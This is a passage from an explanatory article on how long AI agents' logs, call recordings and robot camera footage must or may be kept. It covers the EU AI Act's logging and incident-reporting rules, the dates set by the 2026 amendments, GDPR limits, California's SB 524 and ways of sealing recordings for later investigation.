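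The European Commission's *Article 26* requires records to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been too short for the Anthropic incident that took seven months to discover.

A voice agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk. The pharmacy's refill agent probably wouldn't be, unless its software counted as a medical device. A monitor added to oversee the agent might be high-risk even if the agent isn't, because Annex III covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which could include software that detects distress in callers' voices. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotions, so software that detects only slurred speech may not be covered.

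### Whether an "event" includes what the system perceived

The Act doesn't define "event". *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation.

These purposes support a broad reading. If an agent causes harm because it misread a photograph, a log without the photograph may not help anyone identify the risk. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging each use of the model, partly to identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

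Another part of Article 12 supports a narrower reading. Logs from systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition cameras, must at least include the input data for any search that produced a match. Lawmakers would have had less reason to specify this if all event logs already had to include inputs. But they may only have wanted to set a firm minimum for an especially sensitive use.

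Even that minimum has a gap, because a camera system has to log the image when it wrongly identifies a passer-by but not when it fails to recognise a wanted person. An investigator could therefore examine the false matches but not the misses.

The minimum also leaves unclear which version of an image to keep. The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on which the system bases an output. If the system includes the camera and the harness, the input data could be the full-size image or the smaller one that the model received.

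*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This demanding interpretation is not legally binding, and for now a company could plausibly claim that a log of times, tool calls and outputs complies without any sound or images. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question.

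### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a company could keep selling new units of an old design without adding logs. It is less clear how the exemption will apply to agents, because their developers often replace the underlying AI model and that might count as a significant change in design.

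Many robots will instead be covered by machinery law. The amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12, 19 and 73, but the list leaves out Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, so a factory using a robot may not have that duty. Road vehicles also fall outside the main regime, and their recorders have separate rules.

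### Reporting an incident and preserving the evidence

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A near miss doesn't count, although it may reveal the same fault.

The European Commission's *Article 73* says the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time to investigate can submit an incomplete report first.

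Sources give different start dates for this duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the general start date of the Act. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems. The amendments postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. The Latvian reading makes more practical sense, because until Article 6 applies it is hard to say who would have to report.

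After a serious incident, the provider must investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule doesn't require their permission, nor does it expressly require the provider to keep every record.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule broadly, telling providers to consider whether a change affects the data available to investigators or investigators' ability to reconstruct events. Examples include changes to log files and sensor data. Software updates and configuration changes to the components involved can also fall under the rule.

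Suppose a high-risk version of the pharmacy agent missed the caller's penicillin allergy and she went to hospital. The provider would want to fix the noise filter quickly, but under the draft it should inform the authorities first. Replaying the recorded input on a copy of the model wouldn't raise the same problem, because it leaves the original system unchanged. Routine deletion is harder to classify, because automatically erasing audio after 30 days isn't part of an investigation but could still prevent one. A provider would be wise to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

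If the same company develops both an agent and the general-purpose model it uses, incident reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. It can use its powers for five years after an infringement, ten times the minimum period for keeping logs, but an order can't restore data a company has already deleted.

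### The logging standard

Companies will look to technical standards to learn what an adequate log contains. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Its scope also uses the word "events", so it doesn't settle whether a log has to include what a system saw or heard.

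Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while a separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one relates it to the Act. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already refers to ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists its European version as a final draft.

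Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the EU's AI Act once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, mentions only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. So a company designing its logs now can't rely on that presumption.

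### A police report linked to its recording

California's SB 524 is more specific about sources. Since January 2026, it has required police agencies to disclose when an officer used AI to write all or part of an official report. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, and maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio recordings used to create the report.

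These rules address a gap shown by Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from the audio of body-camera recordings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the product didn't keep its original drafts. Without the draft, a defence lawyer who finds an error in a report can't tell whether the AI or the officer introduced it. A lawyer who has the draft and the recording can compare both with the final report.

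SB 524 requires the agency to identify the recording, but separate rules determine how long the agency keeps it. California's guidance on body cameras recommends at least two years for recordings of events such as arrests and uses of force, and at least 60 days for recordings with no evidential value. If an agency keeps a report for longer than its recording, the audit trail will eventually point to a file that no longer exists. A better rule would link the two retention periods.

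SB 524 also restricts what vendors may do with the material an agency gives them. A similar rule for other AI agents could require each summary to link to its source without letting the vendor freely use that source.

### Data protection law and the right to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings and transcripts of identifiable people. Under Article 5, companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The possibility that a recording will be useful someday is therefore a weak reason to store every call. A company can make a stronger case if it explains which incidents it needs to investigate and how long they usually take to discover.

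The AI Act doesn't override these limits. When the European Union amended the Act, it kept the GDPR fully applicable, apart from specific provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing. The meaning of "events" therefore matters for privacy too. If the Act requires a company to log the audio, the company can cite that legal obligation as its lawful basis for keeping it. If the Act requires only a list of events, the company needs another lawful basis to keep the audio, and for health information it must also meet the stricter conditions of Article 9 of the GDPR.

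People can ask a company to erase their data, but the right has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Article 18 also lets people who need their data for a legal claim ask a company to keep it when the company would otherwise delete it. The company may then store the data but make almost no other use of it. A caller harmed by the pharmacy agent could use this right to preserve her recording, as long as she asked before the pharmacy deleted it.

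Regulators' guidance can conflict with what an investigator wants. In its 2021 guidelines on virtual voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, recommends filtering out background voices. Filtering protects other people in the room, but it would also remove the evidence that someone was telling the pharmacy's caller what to answer.

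Keeping only the transcript doesn't avoid these duties, because it still contains what the speaker said, even if it is a poor record of how they sounded. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and of failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked it to. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

### Calls and voiceprints

US federal law generally allows someone to record a call if one party consents. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent, so a pharmacy there should tell callers at the start that the call is being recorded.

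The software company may also need consent. In February 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI to proceed. The plaintiffs argued that Google was a third party listening to their calls, and the judge found it was enough at that stage to allege that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. If that view prevails, a company won't be able to avoid liability just by deleting the audio and keeping a transcript, because its software will already have processed the call.

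Illinois has a separate law on biometric identifiers, which include voiceprints. A company must get a written release before collecting a voiceprint. It must destroy the voiceprint once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Software can make a voiceprint from an ordinary recording by extracting features that identify the speaker, but the recording itself isn't necessarily a voiceprint. The law exempts information captured from patients in a health care setting. This exemption may cover the pharmacy but wouldn't cover a restaurant's ordering agent.

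A developer can reduce this risk by storing recordings without computing anything that identifies the speaker. Disguising the voice would reduce the risk further, but it could distort the slurring or hesitation that a reviewer needs to hear.

### Bystanders and robot cameras

A robot's cameras record people who never chose to use it. A shop can put a sign beside a fixed camera, but a delivery robot's camera moves along the street, so many people will be in view before they can read any notice. People who use a robot at home can't assume that the GDPR's exemption for household activities applies to them. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath.

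Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, longer storage needs more justification, especially beyond 72 hours. The guidelines concern video surveillance, such as cameras that protect property, where an owner can usually discover damage within a day or two. A robot's misjudgement may take longer to discover, but an operator would have to justify keeping the recordings for that extra time.

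Under the same guidelines, video of a person counts as biometric data in the sense of Article 9 only when software processes it to identify them. An operator could therefore keep images for safety investigations while prohibiting face recognition on them. Blurring faces would protect bystanders further, but a bystander may be the person investigators most need to see, as in the Tempe crash. With the face blurred, they might be unable to tell why the robot failed to detect that person.

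People with access to data can misuse it even if it was collected with consent. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contractors labeling training images from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum had shared some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot, the manufacturer, said the people testing the robots had agreed to the data collection, but they probably did not expect the images to be shared this way.

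### What AI companies keep by default

Model developers keep some of the data that passes through their servers, mainly to detect abuse. These retention periods come from the developers' published terms in 2025, and a customer should check the current terms.

| Company | Usual period for developers' inputs and outputs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Anthropic | 30 days |
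| Google, Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring |

Anthropic's terms also allowed it to keep content for up to two years if its filters flagged a violation of its usage policy. This helps investigators only if the filters flagged the incident, and an agent that misheard a dose wouldn't normally have violated the policy.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores almost none of this. A hospital may want such a contract so that fewer companies hold its patients' data, but an investigator then depends on whatever the hospital's own harness saved.

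The AI Act may not help, because its retention duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. A customer with a zero-retention contract should therefore decide before launch what its harness will save.

A court order can change these periods. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI said its duty to keep new data ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

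### Richer records without routine surveillance

People harmed by an agent have a strong interest in more detailed records. Without the recording, a patient who received the wrong medicine may be unable to prove what she told the agent, while the company can point to a transcript its own software wrote. Recordings can also clear a worker or customer whom the transcript wrongly blames. And a company that is allowed to delete everything quickly has less reason to find out how often its agent fails.

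But most calls involve no incident, and recording everything affects everyone who calls. A pharmacy's archive would reveal illnesses, family arguments and the voices of people who didn't know they were on the line. Employers could use an agent's screen recordings to measure how fast its human colleagues work. A promise to use records only for a stated purpose may not hold. In the New York Times case, chats that people wrote for their own reasons became evidence in someone else's lawsuit.

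AI companies could copy a compromise from aviation, which gives the public a lossy record but lets the investigators who have to check it hear the original. Cockpit voice recorders keep only the most recent audio, and investigators listen to it after an accident. US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, although the agency can release the relevant parts of a transcript.

A pharmacy could similarly encrypt each call recording, delete it after a fixed period, and give half the decryption key to an independent body. Staff couldn't browse the recordings, and the pharmacy and the independent body would both have to agree to open one after a complaint or a suspected error. The caller should also be able to request this, because otherwise the pharmacy could protect itself by refusing. The system should log each time a recording is opened, so that an auditor can check.

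Sealing recordings makes oversight harder, because a monitor can't search them. If the pharmacy opens only calls that someone complains about, it will miss harm that nobody notices. Monitoring calls live and letting auditors open a random sample would reduce that risk, but callers would have to know about both, and those in the sample would lose some privacy.
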